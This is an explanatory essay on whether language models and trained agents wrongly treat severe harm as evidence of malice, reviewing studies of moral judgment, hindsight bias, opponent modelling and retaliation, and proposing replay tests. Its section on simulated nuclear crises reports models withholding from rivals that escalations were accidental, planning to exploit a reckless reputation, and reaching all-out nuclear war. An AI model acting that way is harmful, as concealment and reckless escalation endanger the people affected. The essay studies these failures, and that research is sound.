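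Fine-tuning does not make every judgment a model gives more like people's. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared older models with people on 206 stories from cognitive science. The models included two versions of GPT-3.5, the later of which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The later version agreed with people slightly more often about what caused an event (41% against 38%, within the margin of error) but less often about whether an act was morally permissible (20% against 32%).

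Raimondi and colleagues' study is limited as evidence on the severity effect mainly because it compares good outcomes with bad ones, rather than harms of differing severity. The larger Gemma models they tested also rated harmful side effects at more than 9.8 out of 10, so a worse harm could hardly have raised the rating.

### Less malice than people see

Wu and Shi's main experiment suggests that models attribute malice less readily than people do. In their story, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that patients never received. Depending on the version, he tells nobody, the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. On a scale from 1 to 6, people and models rated 12 statements about his motives, including that he wanted to harm others, humiliate them or make them look bad.

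Gemma 4 12B rated these hostile motives 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did. When the doctor reported his colleague, four frontier models from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1) rated them 0.08 to 1.71 points lower, and five older models 0.69 to 2.35 points lower. All of these models also rated the doctor's concern to help others higher than people did. However, Gemma rated the doctor who kept quiet below the human average on the good motives too.

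The difference is clearer when nobody suggests a motive. In a similar story, an employee named Stephan learns that his colleagues at an insurance company have misled customers, and he tells someone. An earlier study asked 201 people to explain in their own words why he did so. Depending on whom he told, 8.5% to 16.3% of them mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Gemma was given a sentence about what Stephan wanted and completed it 100 times for each version of the story. It named such a motive in 0% to 1% of its answers.

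Wu and Shi then added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge, and the figure rose to between 55% and 93%. A control sentence about Stephan moving an armchair left it at 0% to 7%. Nobody gave the grudge version to people, so we can't tell whether Gemma's increase was larger than theirs would be. But Gemma can evidently attribute malice when the story gives a reason for it.

A model might represent malice internally but not mention it, since fine-tuning could discourage unkind remarks. To test this, Wu and Shi used a *linear probe*, a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal state how strongly it represents a motive. They put the probe's readings and the model's ratings on the same scale, where 0 is the level for texts that state the opposite motive and 1 is the level for texts that state the motive itself. When the doctor told the authorities, the probe's reading for hostility was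 0.16 and the model's rating was 0.01, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. When the story said that he wanted to harm his colleague, the probe's reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01.

So Gemma was probably not hiding a suspicion. Its good opinion of the doctor matched its internal state less closely. It rated his sense of duty at 1.26, while the internal reading was 0.66. A probe detects only the kind of signal it is designed to detect, and Wu and Shi could not examine the internal states of the Claude models.

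One comparison comes close to varying severity. A story in a national newspaper presumably does the colleague more damage than a note to the compliance office, and both people and Gemma attributed the most hostility to the doctor who went to the press. Gemma's internal reading rose to 0.53. But the doctor chose the more damaging route, so this is a reasonable inference from his action rather than a reaction to the outcome.

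The two studies of models do not necessarily conflict, because they asked different questions. Raimondi and colleagues, who found that models readily call harm intentional, asked whether someone caused a harm "intentionally". Wu and Shi, who found that models tend not to attribute malice, asked what someone wanted. People also answer those questions differently about the chairman. The stories differ too, since Bill does not care whether babies die, whereas the doctor exposes a fraud. Comparing the two tendencies would require asking a model both questions about the same story.

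### Hindsight and luck in models

*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida et al., 2023) repeated eight experiments on moral and legal judgment with GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2. GPT-4's answers matched people's best, but even models that closely followed human answers tended to exaggerate the human effects. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports that, in a replication of a study of hindsight and legal responsibility, the effects were much larger in models than in people.

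The effect was exaggerated partly because the models' answers varied less than people's, and a smaller spread of ratings inflates Cohen's *d*. If a model matched the French judges' two average ratings of the mayor but had a standard deviation of only 0.5, its *d* would be 3.7 instead of 1.06. Researchers who compare models with people should therefore also compare the raw differences between average ratings.

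In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested several current models for hindsight bias with 90 everyday situations. Each model estimated how likely an outcome was. In separate sessions, Jhang told the model that the outcome had occurred and asked it to ignore this and estimate how likely the outcome would have seemed from the situation alone. Fischhoff's students still raised their estimates when he gave them a similar instruction.

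GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all gave slightly lower estimates when they knew the outcome than when they did not, at both low and high reasoning settings. The averages fell by at least 0.3 to 2.4 points, depending on the model. Jhang had planned to test only for a rise and does not claim to know why they fell. The models may have overcorrected, or they may have seen the situations in training, since the set is public.

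When Jhang left out the request to set the outcome aside, estimates were 3.9 points higher in Sonnet and 0.9 points higher in Gemini at its high setting. These differences are measured against estimates that the request had lowered, so they do not by themselves show hindsight bias. None of the situations involved deciding whom to blame for a disaster.

More realistic material may be harder for models. Jhang cites Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who found shifts that look like hindsight bias when models saw a patient's complete medical timeline. Li and colleagues (2026) found that models asked to forecast as if they did not know about later events did so imperfectly.

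Hindsight bias can be avoided in a language model in a way that courts cannot use with jurors. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), Christian and Mazor distinguish telling a model to ignore information from keeping the information away from it. They studied discrimination and flattery, but the idea also suits hindsight. A user could give a fresh copy of the model everything an agent knew before an accident and ask it to estimate the risk, without telling it what happened. The copy could not revise its estimate in light of the outcome, as Kneer and Skoczeń's readers could once they knew about the flood deaths.

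Outcome bias also persists in some models. Nakayashiki studied AI agents that write down lessons from their past work and read them before the next job. In each of 256 invented tasks, an agent could use either of two tools, and a log of at least 180 past runs of each tool showed that one was clearly more reliable. The agent had used the more reliable tool, which either worked or failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run, and a fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the log and chose a tool for the next run.

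One more failure should hardly matter for a tool that succeeded in 270 of 300 runs, since it lowers the success rate only from 90% to 89.7%. Yet after a failure, models that read a lesson drawn from it chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% for models that read an irrelevant note instead. Both groups saw the same log and knew about the failure. A lucky success with the worse tool had no comparable effect, since it did not make the lesson more misleading.

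Some of those choices were defensible, because when the log did not show whether failures were independent, a recent failure might mean that the tool had just broken. When the log did show this, the effect was 4.2 percentage points, compared with 18.1 when it did not. The failure clearly affected the choices of six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. For three Claude 5.5 models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, any effect was below 10 percentage points.

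Telling the lesson-writer to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand reduced the share of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. Giving the same instruction after successes and failures, and letting the model answer that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%. Under the ordinary instructions for writing lessons from failures, models had to suggest ways to recover, which may have encouraged them to find a fault where there was none.

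### Testing severity directly

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that raises only the amount of harm in a story and asks a current model about intent. Of the nearest studies, *ManagerBench* (2025) reports that models avoid harm more often when people rate it as more severe, but it tests the models' own choices, not their judgments of other people's. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3, a small model, condemned acts more strongly when it rated the harm as greater. But the acts differed in many ways besides harm, and the study asked about wrongness and punishment, not intent.

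Evidence about foresight gives some reason to expect models to react differently from people. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models about patients whose drinking, smoking or other habits might have made them ill. Models and people held the patients about equally responsible for the habits themselves, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But when patients had not known of the health risks, models lowered their ratings of responsibility more than people did. If this carries over to accidents, models should be more sensitive than people to how severe a harm was foreseen to be, and less sensitive to severity that was due to chance.

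The dam experiment described earlier could be adapted to check this. It would need new stories, since the famous ones and their results may be in a model's training data. In one, Marta runs a company's computers and resents her manager, who has just passed her over for promotion. A colleague tells her there is a small chance that shutting down a server will cause harm, and describes the harm. She shuts it down anyway for an overdue repair, on the night before the manager's big presentation. The actual harm depends on which service another team moved to the server that afternoon without telling anyone.

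The severity scale in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) would suit both the forecast and the outcome, although it was designed for studying models' own choices. Its four levels are a ten-minute wait for an online service, the loss of a month's income, a life-threatening injury and a hundred deaths. Combining four forecasts with four outcomes gives 16 versions of the story, which, like the four versions of the dam story, separate foreseen severity from severity due to chance.

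The researchers would ask the same four questions as for the dam operator, and could ask each in a fresh session so that no answer influences another. They would have to adjust the stories until the ratings for mild harm were near the middle of the scale, because ratings can end up at either extreme. They can stay near the bottom when a story gives no reason for malice, as with Wu and Shi's whistleblower, or reach the top, as with Raimondi and colleagues' larger Gemma models.

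Asking one model about one story a thousand times would show only how steady its answers are. The experiment needs many stories. Since every story appears in all versions, each acts as its own comparison, and to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect the researchers need about

*n* = 10.5 / *d*²

stories, where *d* is now the average difference between two versions divided by the standard deviation of those differences. A small effect (*d* = 0.2) requires about 263 stories. With 16 versions and four questions, that is 16,832 answers per model, or about 185,000 for 11 models. Nakayashiki paid $298 for about 90,000 answers to questions of similar length, so the whole experiment might cost around $600. Thousands of human participants would cost far more.

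If a model rated Marta as wanting the harm more when the actual damage was worse, that would be a mistake, because she could not have known what the other team had moved. If that rating rose with the forecast damage, the result would be harder to interpret, because the rating could reflect her callousness in ignoring the warning. If only the ratings of "intentionally" rose with the forecast, the meaning of the word would be the more likely explanation.

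Another set of stories should leave the cause open, as in the proposed test with the warehouse fire. The model would read only that a server had failed and how much harm followed, then estimate the probability of sabotage. In other sessions, the same model would estimate the probability of sabotage before reading about the damage, and how often failures lead to each level of harm. The average of its estimates after learning the damage, weighted by those frequencies, should equal its estimate beforehand. This tests whether the estimates are consistent without requiring the true rate of sabotage. For example, if minor harm and catastrophe are the only outcomes, estimates of 5% beforehand, 6% after minor harm and 30% after a catastrophe cannot all be right, because any weighted average of 6% and 30% is at least 6%.

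## Agents that learn to model other agents

A language model can learn the severity effect from human writing. An agent trained by trial and error on a numerical reward may never have been given any text about blame. It often still needs an *opponent model*, which predicts what another agent wants or will do, and this model could come to treat a large loss as a sign of hostility. It could learn this from harms that people had labelled, or from practice opponents if the hostile ones did the most damage. The agent could also have no estimate of intent and simply retaliate more strongly after larger losses.

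### Labels from people

Suppose reviewers read reports of past incidents and label each one an attack or an accident, and developers reward the agent for agreeing with them. The agent then learns the reviewers' errors along with their knowledge. In the invented figures used earlier, 14.5 of every 1,000 incidents are catastrophes, and 5 of those catastrophes are attacks. If reviewers recognise every attack but also mistake a fifth of the catastrophic accidents for attacks, they will label 6.9 of the 14.5 catastrophes as attacks. The agent will learn that a catastrophe has a 48% chance of being an attack, when the true figure is 34%. More labels from the same reviewers would make the agent more confident in the 48% figure without correcting it.

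The size of the error depends on the question reviewers answer. In the experiments on people, worse outcomes caused by luck reliably raised blame but mostly did not change ratings of intent. Reviewers who rate how much the other party is to blame would therefore pass on a strong severity effect, while those who judge what it was trying to do would pass on a weak one or none. Using a language model as the reviewer might produce the opposite error, since Wu and Shi found that models attribute less malice than people do unless the story gives a reason for it.

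In a simulation, developers don't need reviewers. They wrote the opponents, so they know which ones are hostile.

### Practice opponents that do too much damage

Even if every label of intent is correct, an agent can learn to infer intent too readily from severe harm. Developers who build hostile practice opponents usually make them effective, because a weak attacker teaches the agent little. They tend to add accidents as an afterthought, for example by giving a harmless opponent a small chance of making the wrong move. A catastrophe in training is therefore likely to be an attack, and the agent earns more reward by treating it as a likely attack.

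Problems arise when the agent leaves training and encounters accidents worse than those it trained on. Suppose that 5% of incidents are attacks in both settings, and that attacks are equally destructive in both.

| | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that end in catastrophe | 10% | 10% |
| Accidents that end in catastrophe | 1% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 2 |
| Catastrophes per 1,000 incidents | 14.5 | 52.5 |
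| Chance that a catastrophe was an attack | 34% | 9.5% |

After a catastrophe, the agent still estimates a 34% chance of an attack, although the correct figure is now about 10%. Nobody taught it to blame anyone. It makes this error because it applies an inference that was sound in one setting to another where the probabilities are different.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) mentions a real case in which accidents became more damaging. Crawlers competing to collect language-model training data from small code-hosting websites took some of the sites down. Their traffic looked like a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a site with requests until it fails. A defensive agent that had learned from traffic at a time when clumsy crawlers seldom brought down a whole site would have had good statistical grounds for calling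 this an attack.

Continuing to learn may not correct the agent's error unless someone tells it which catastrophes were accidents. Without that information, it observes only that catastrophes have become 3.6 times as common. If it keeps its old figures for how destructive attacks and accidents are, it can explain the rise only by concluding that attacks have become more frequent. To produce 52.5 catastrophes per 1,000 incidents, about 47% of all incidents would have to be attacks. The agent would then put the chance that a given catastrophe was an attack at 90%, so learning would have made its error much worse. A full record of minor and moderate incidents might expose the mistake, but only if the agent can doubt its figures for accidents as well as its figure for how common attacks are.

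Retaliation can also hide the agent's mistake. If the agent strikes back at a harmless neighbour it suspects and the neighbour retaliates, the agent has now seen a real attack that seems to confirm its suspicion.

### When a belief should lead to a response

A wrong probability does harm only when it changes what the agent does. The rule for retaliating governments applies here too. If *B* is the gain from answering a real attack and *C* is the loss from answering an accident, a response gains more than it loses on average when the probability of an attack exceeds *C* / (*B* + *C*). With *B* = 3 and *C* = 1, the threshold is 25%. The agent retaliates when it shouldn't, because it estimates the probability at 34% when the true figure is 9.5%.

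In training, a policy of striking after every catastrophe gains 5 × 3 = 15 from the real attacks and loses 9.5 × 1 = 9.5 from the accidents, a net gain of 5.5 per 1,000 incidents. In use, the same policy gains 15 and loses 47.5, a net loss of 32.5. A developer who looked only at the training results would think the policy worked.

High stakes can justify responding even when an attack is unlikely. If whoever caused a catastrophe might do it again, responding to a real attack is worth more. With *B* = 12 and *C* = 1, the threshold falls to 7.7%, so an agent that correctly estimates the probability of an attack at 9.5% should respond. If retaliation might start a war, *C* rises and so does the threshold. Neither change affects the probability that the harm was an attack. An agent may reasonably respond to a harm it thinks was probably an accident, because being wrong would be so harmful, but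 it would be a mistake to conclude for that reason that the harm was probably an attack.

The distinction matters even if both agents take the same action, because other decisions also depend on the estimate of intent, such as what the agent reports to its operators or whether it trades with the suspect next month. Mistakes in those decisions have their own consequences, and an estimate with caution already built in will distort all of them.

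Many agents trained by reward output an action without stating a probability, so their actions alone don't show whether they have an inflated estimate of hostility or a low threshold for striking. An experimenter can separate the two by changing the payoffs while keeping the evidence the same. If an agent strikes when *B* = 3 and *C* = 1, where the threshold is 25%, but holds back when *B* = 1.5 and *C* = 1, where the threshold is 40%, it is behaving as though the chance of an attack were between 25% and 40%. This works only if the agent has learned to respond sensibly to payoffs, which the experimenter would have to check on cases with known odds.

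### Retaliation with no estimate of intent

An agent can punish large losses more than small ones without representing what anybody wanted. Retaliation is a good way to sustain cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the game repeats, a player can make defection unprofitable by copying the other's last move, a strategy called tit-for-tat.

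Tit-for-tat requires seeing what the other player did. For games where that is impossible, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, built an agent that looks only at its own rewards. It calculates how much it could expect to have earned by now with a cooperative partner and with a selfish one, and sets a threshold between the two. It cooperates while its total is above the threshold and defects when the total falls below it. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that this works in the long run in a large class of games, because luck averages out.

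In shorter games it may not. Peysakhovich and Lerer used a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2, so two cooperative players hit the ball back and forth without scoring. In a "risky" variant, the other player loses 20 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The average loss is still 2, so scoring is just as selfish, but the actual loss depends on chance.

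They compared their agent, which watches rewards, with an older one that judges each of its partner's moves by its expected consequences. In ordinary Pong, a partner facing the reward-watching agent earned 3.3 more by cooperating than by defecting. In risky Pong, it earned 5.7 less by cooperating, because a defector could often score many times before a costly point revealed the defection. A partner facing the older agent earned 2.6 more by cooperating in ordinary Pong and 2.5 more in risky Pong.

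The reward-watching agents retaliated too little against selfish partners who had been lucky. The same mechanism should make them retaliate too much against a well-meaning partner who scores once by mistake, so that the agent loses 20 points. That seems to have been rare here, since cooperative players almost never score and two reward-watching agents did nearly as well together in the risky game (−0.2) as in the ordinary one (0). A game with more frequent mistakes would be a harder test. Developers can make the threshold for retaliation more lenient to spare more unlucky partners, but then more selfish partners also go unpunished.

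Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that people share their agent's weakness. In the "trembling hand" game, the agent would treat an unfair roll as a defection no matter which die its partner had chosen, and many of the human players also punished partners for bad luck.

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, made the size of the loss count directly. Their agents, called Reciprocators, keep a running balance with each opponent. An opponent's move changes the balance by the difference it makes to the Reciprocator's expected future reward, compared with what the opponent would do on average. The Reciprocator's own effect on the opponent is then subtracted, so that debts can be paid off. At each step the agent earns a bonus:

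bonus = balance so far × effect of its current move on the opponent

If an opponent has made the agent lose 2 points, the balance is −2. A move that makes the opponent lose 1 point has an effect of −1, so it earns the agent a bonus of 2. If the agent had lost 10 points, the same move would earn 10. The incentive to hurt the opponent is therefore proportional to the damage the opponent has done, whether or not the opponent meant to do it.

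But the balance uses *expected* losses. If the agent's estimates are accurate, luck that strikes after the opponent's move should not affect it, and a point in risky Pong should add 2 to the debt whether the agent lost 20 or nothing. A Reciprocator could therefore ignore severity that is due to chance and still punish an opponent who pressed a harmful button by mistake as heavily as one who pressed it on purpose.

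Developers now train language models in a similar way. Piche and colleagues found that ordinary reward training made models greedy in three games about sharing and cooperation. They then used Advantage Alignment, which adds a term to the training signal. A move's *advantage* is how much better it turned out than the average alternative. The added term multiplies the opponent's advantage from the agent's current move by a discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages. Training therefore strengthens moves that help the opponent if the agent has been doing well, and weakens them in proportion to the agent's losses if it has been doing badly. Agents trained this way cooperated with one another and stopped cooperating with greedy players.

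Piche and colleagues also removed some of the luck by playing each game many times with the same random events and comparing each result with the average of the others. This cancels the luck common to every copy, but it would not cancel all the luck in risky Pong. If the random events set the penalty for losing a point at 20, the copies in which the opponent scores will differ by 20 from the copies in which it doesn't. Only averaging over many different sets of random events would bring the penalty back to 2.

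Agents do not necessarily retaliate by nature. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which language-model agents contribute to a common fund and can then pay to punish one another. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12, close to none. The agents also tended to punish the most generous contributors. Agents that scale retaliation to their losses do so because developers trained them to, and developers could train them differently.

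### Estimating intent directly

A better-designed agent infers whether the other agent's action was intentional. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) studies a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player's chosen move flips to the opposite one with a fixed probability, ε, so a player who sees a defection has to decide whether it was deliberate. The paper uses *active inference*, a framework from theoretical neuroscience in which an agent keeps a probabilistic model of the hidden causes of what it sees and chooses actions that both reduce its uncertainty and lead to outcomes it prefers.

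The agent learns *p*, the probability that the other player will mean to cooperate after a round in which both meant to. When it then sees a defection, Bayes' theorem gives

P(meant to cooperate) = ε*p* / [ε*p* + (1 − ε)(1 − *p*)]

The agent forgives a defection if the chance that it was a slip is above one half. With a 10% error rate, the agents had learned a *p* of 0.907 after 500 rounds, so a single defection had a 52% chance of being a slip. With a 15% error rate, *p* had fallen to 0.761 and the chance to 36%.

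The formula does not include the size of the loss. A player who cooperates while the other defects gets 0 points instead of 3, but if every payoff were a hundred times larger, the same ε and *p* would give the same probability. Payoffs matter only when the agent decides what to do, so belief and response are separate, as the threshold rule requires.

Higher stakes could still affect the belief indirectly. If they made both agents quicker to defect, each would see more real defections and correctly learn a lower *p*, because its opponent had become more hostile. Something similar happened in the experiments even with fixed payoffs. When two of these agents played each other, mutual cooperation fell from about 60% to 25% as the error rate rose from 10% to 15%. The agents could still distinguish errors from hostility, but once one retaliated over an error, the other correctly recognised the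 retaliation as a real defection, which led to further hostility. Against an opponent that always played tit-for-tat, cooperation declined as errors became more common but did not collapse.

Mahadew and Shock gave their agent the true error rate, and without it the agent would be more vulnerable to misjudging defections. Suppose slips happen 10% of the time but the agent assumes 5%. With *p* still at 0.907, it would put the chance that a defection was a slip at 34% instead of the correct 52%, and would retaliate. The practice opponents that caused too few catastrophic accidents lead to the same kind of error.

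The game also has only one size of defection, so the formula does not need a term for severity. If the damage varied and deliberate defectors tended to do more of it, the formula would also need a likelihood ratio for the damage, and an agent that left it out would be ignoring evidence.

Language-model agents can also infer hidden roles. Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Latent Intentions*, use a word game in which five of six players receive the same word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the "spy", receives a different one, such as "apple". No player is told who the spy is. Each player describes their word in a sentence, without lying, and then everyone votes to remove a suspect. Agents that first guessed the other players' roles and reasoned from those guesses did better than agents that reasoned only from the descriptions, and adding a program that checks logical proofs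 helped further. As spies, the agents with the checker won 17.08% of games on average.

These estimates cannot depend on the size of a loss, because nobody in the game suffers one. Quan and colleagues treat the hidden role as the player's intention, but being the odd one out is not the same as wanting to do harm. The results, which come from models that are now old, are evidence that language models can infer a hidden fact about others from what they say. They don't show whether severe harm would distort that inference.

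### Accidents in simulated crises

The closest thing to a real accusation is in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action on a scale from surrender to all-out nuclear war. When a side chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would push the action one to three steps higher. The side that had the accident knew about it, but its opponent saw only the harsher action.

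Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. Payne reports that no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions prompted models to consider doing so. Payne also reports that models mistook their opponents' accidents for deliberate aggression. After one of Claude's accidents, Gemini judged that Claude was "willing to shatter international norms to avoid the appearance of weakness". Some models planned to exploit a reputation for recklessness that they had gained by accident.

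Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character rather than their circumstances. The label is partly fair, because a model that had already had an accident had evidence that accidents occurred and might have considered whether its rival had had one too. But about 7% of moves were accidents (46 of roughly 660), so a player who assumed that any given move was deliberate would usually have been right. The quotations show that models failed to consider an accident, but they don't show how far off the models' estimates were.

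The simulation reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action that an accident escalated. Accidents in this simulation can only make an act more severe, so they should be overrepresented among the worst acts. A rival who treated extremity as proof of resolve would be most likely to misjudge those acts. Three cases are too few to measure the effect, but they show how a simple rule about accidents can turn severity into evidence against intent.

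The simulation also builds in a severity effect. Each model received a record of its opponent's past behaviour in which older acts faded, but acts that went far beyond what the opponent had announced stayed prominent regardless of age. Payne designed the record this way to imitate human memory. A large accident could therefore count against the model that caused it for the rest of the game, while a small one would fade.

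Payne's analysis of the responses to accidents does not separate one-step jumps from three-step jumps. The results are public, so somebody could compare the two, but with 46 accidents the comparison would detect only a large difference.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have kept an agent's conduct the same, let chance change the damage, and measured what another agent inferred. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), experimenters forced one agent to break a profitable arrangement in which each limited itself to 3.75 units. It jumped to 5.625, and the other agent responded with 5, slightly more than would have maximised its own profit. When the experimenters then made the offender cut back to 2.5, the other agent returned to 3.75. The other agent thus retaliated and then forgave, but the experiment tested only one size of betrayal. *Understanding LLM Agent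 Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) varies the absolute size of payoffs in repeated games, but it classifies the agents' own intentions, not the ones they attribute to others.

### A replay test

The missing experiment is simple to run on software agents because an experimenter can give an agent the same history before every trial, whereas a human juror can't judge a case, forget it and judge it again.

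1. Record an episode in which another agent does something harmful and luck then decides how much harm it causes. Risky Pong already works like this, and so would the dam, if an agent operated the gate.
2. Switch off the observing agent's learning and return it to its state just before the damage. Then replay the episode several times with exactly the same conduct and different damage.
3. After each replay, measure the agent's estimate of intent. Some agents have an explicit estimate to read off, and a language model can answer a question. For agents that only act, change *B* and *C* and find where they switch from holding to striking.
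4. Compare the estimates. If the agent could see both the conduct and the fact that luck decided the damage, they should be the same.

Experimenters who test language models can specify past events instead of recording them. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), a study of whether language-model agents apologise, experimenters specify the outcome of the previous round and then observe what the agents do next. A replay test could specify the conduct and the damage in the same way.

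An agent that always put the chance of an attack at 5% would pass, so the test needs two further checks. In the first, the damage stays the same but the conduct changes. For example, the other agent now waits until the channel is blocked before opening the gate, and the estimate should rise. In the second, as in the test with the warehouse fire, the agent sees the damage but not the conduct. Its estimate should rise by about as much as the likelihood ratio in its current environment implies. An agent that trained where the ratio was 10 but now operates where it is 2 could pass the replay and fail this check.

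The agent may reasonably respond differently from one replay to the next, since a larger loss can make a repeat more damaging. An experimenter who counted only retaliations would therefore conclude that the agent's belief about intent was biased, when the agent had sensibly changed its threshold for retaliating.

Estimates will never match exactly, and the payoffs determine how much drift matters. In the earlier example, the correct odds of an attack are 2 to 19, and the threshold for striking is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. The agent's estimate of the odds would have to be more than three times too high before it struck wrongly. It would still hold back if it believed the likelihood ratio was 6, but it would strike if it believed the ratio was 10. If the correct estimate were closer to the threshold, a smaller drift would change the decision.

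Of the agents described above, the one that tracks its own rewards would probably fail, because a point that causes a loss leaves it with a different total than a harmless one. Mahadew and Shock's agent would pass, because its formula doesn't include the loss. An agent that learned from labels would fail if its reviewers had let bad luck affect their verdicts.

The agent whose practice opponents were overly destructive is the hardest to predict. It saw both conduct and damage in training, and the two usually indicated the same intent, so it may have learned to rely on damage because damage is easier to read. Developers could prevent this by randomizing the damage in many training episodes, for attackers and harmless opponents alike. But if they randomized it in every episode, the agent would learn that damage is never a clue to intent and would ignore it after a real explosion with no witnesses,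 when it may be the best evidence available. Training needs episodes with and without randomized damage, and enough information for the agent to tell which kind it is in.
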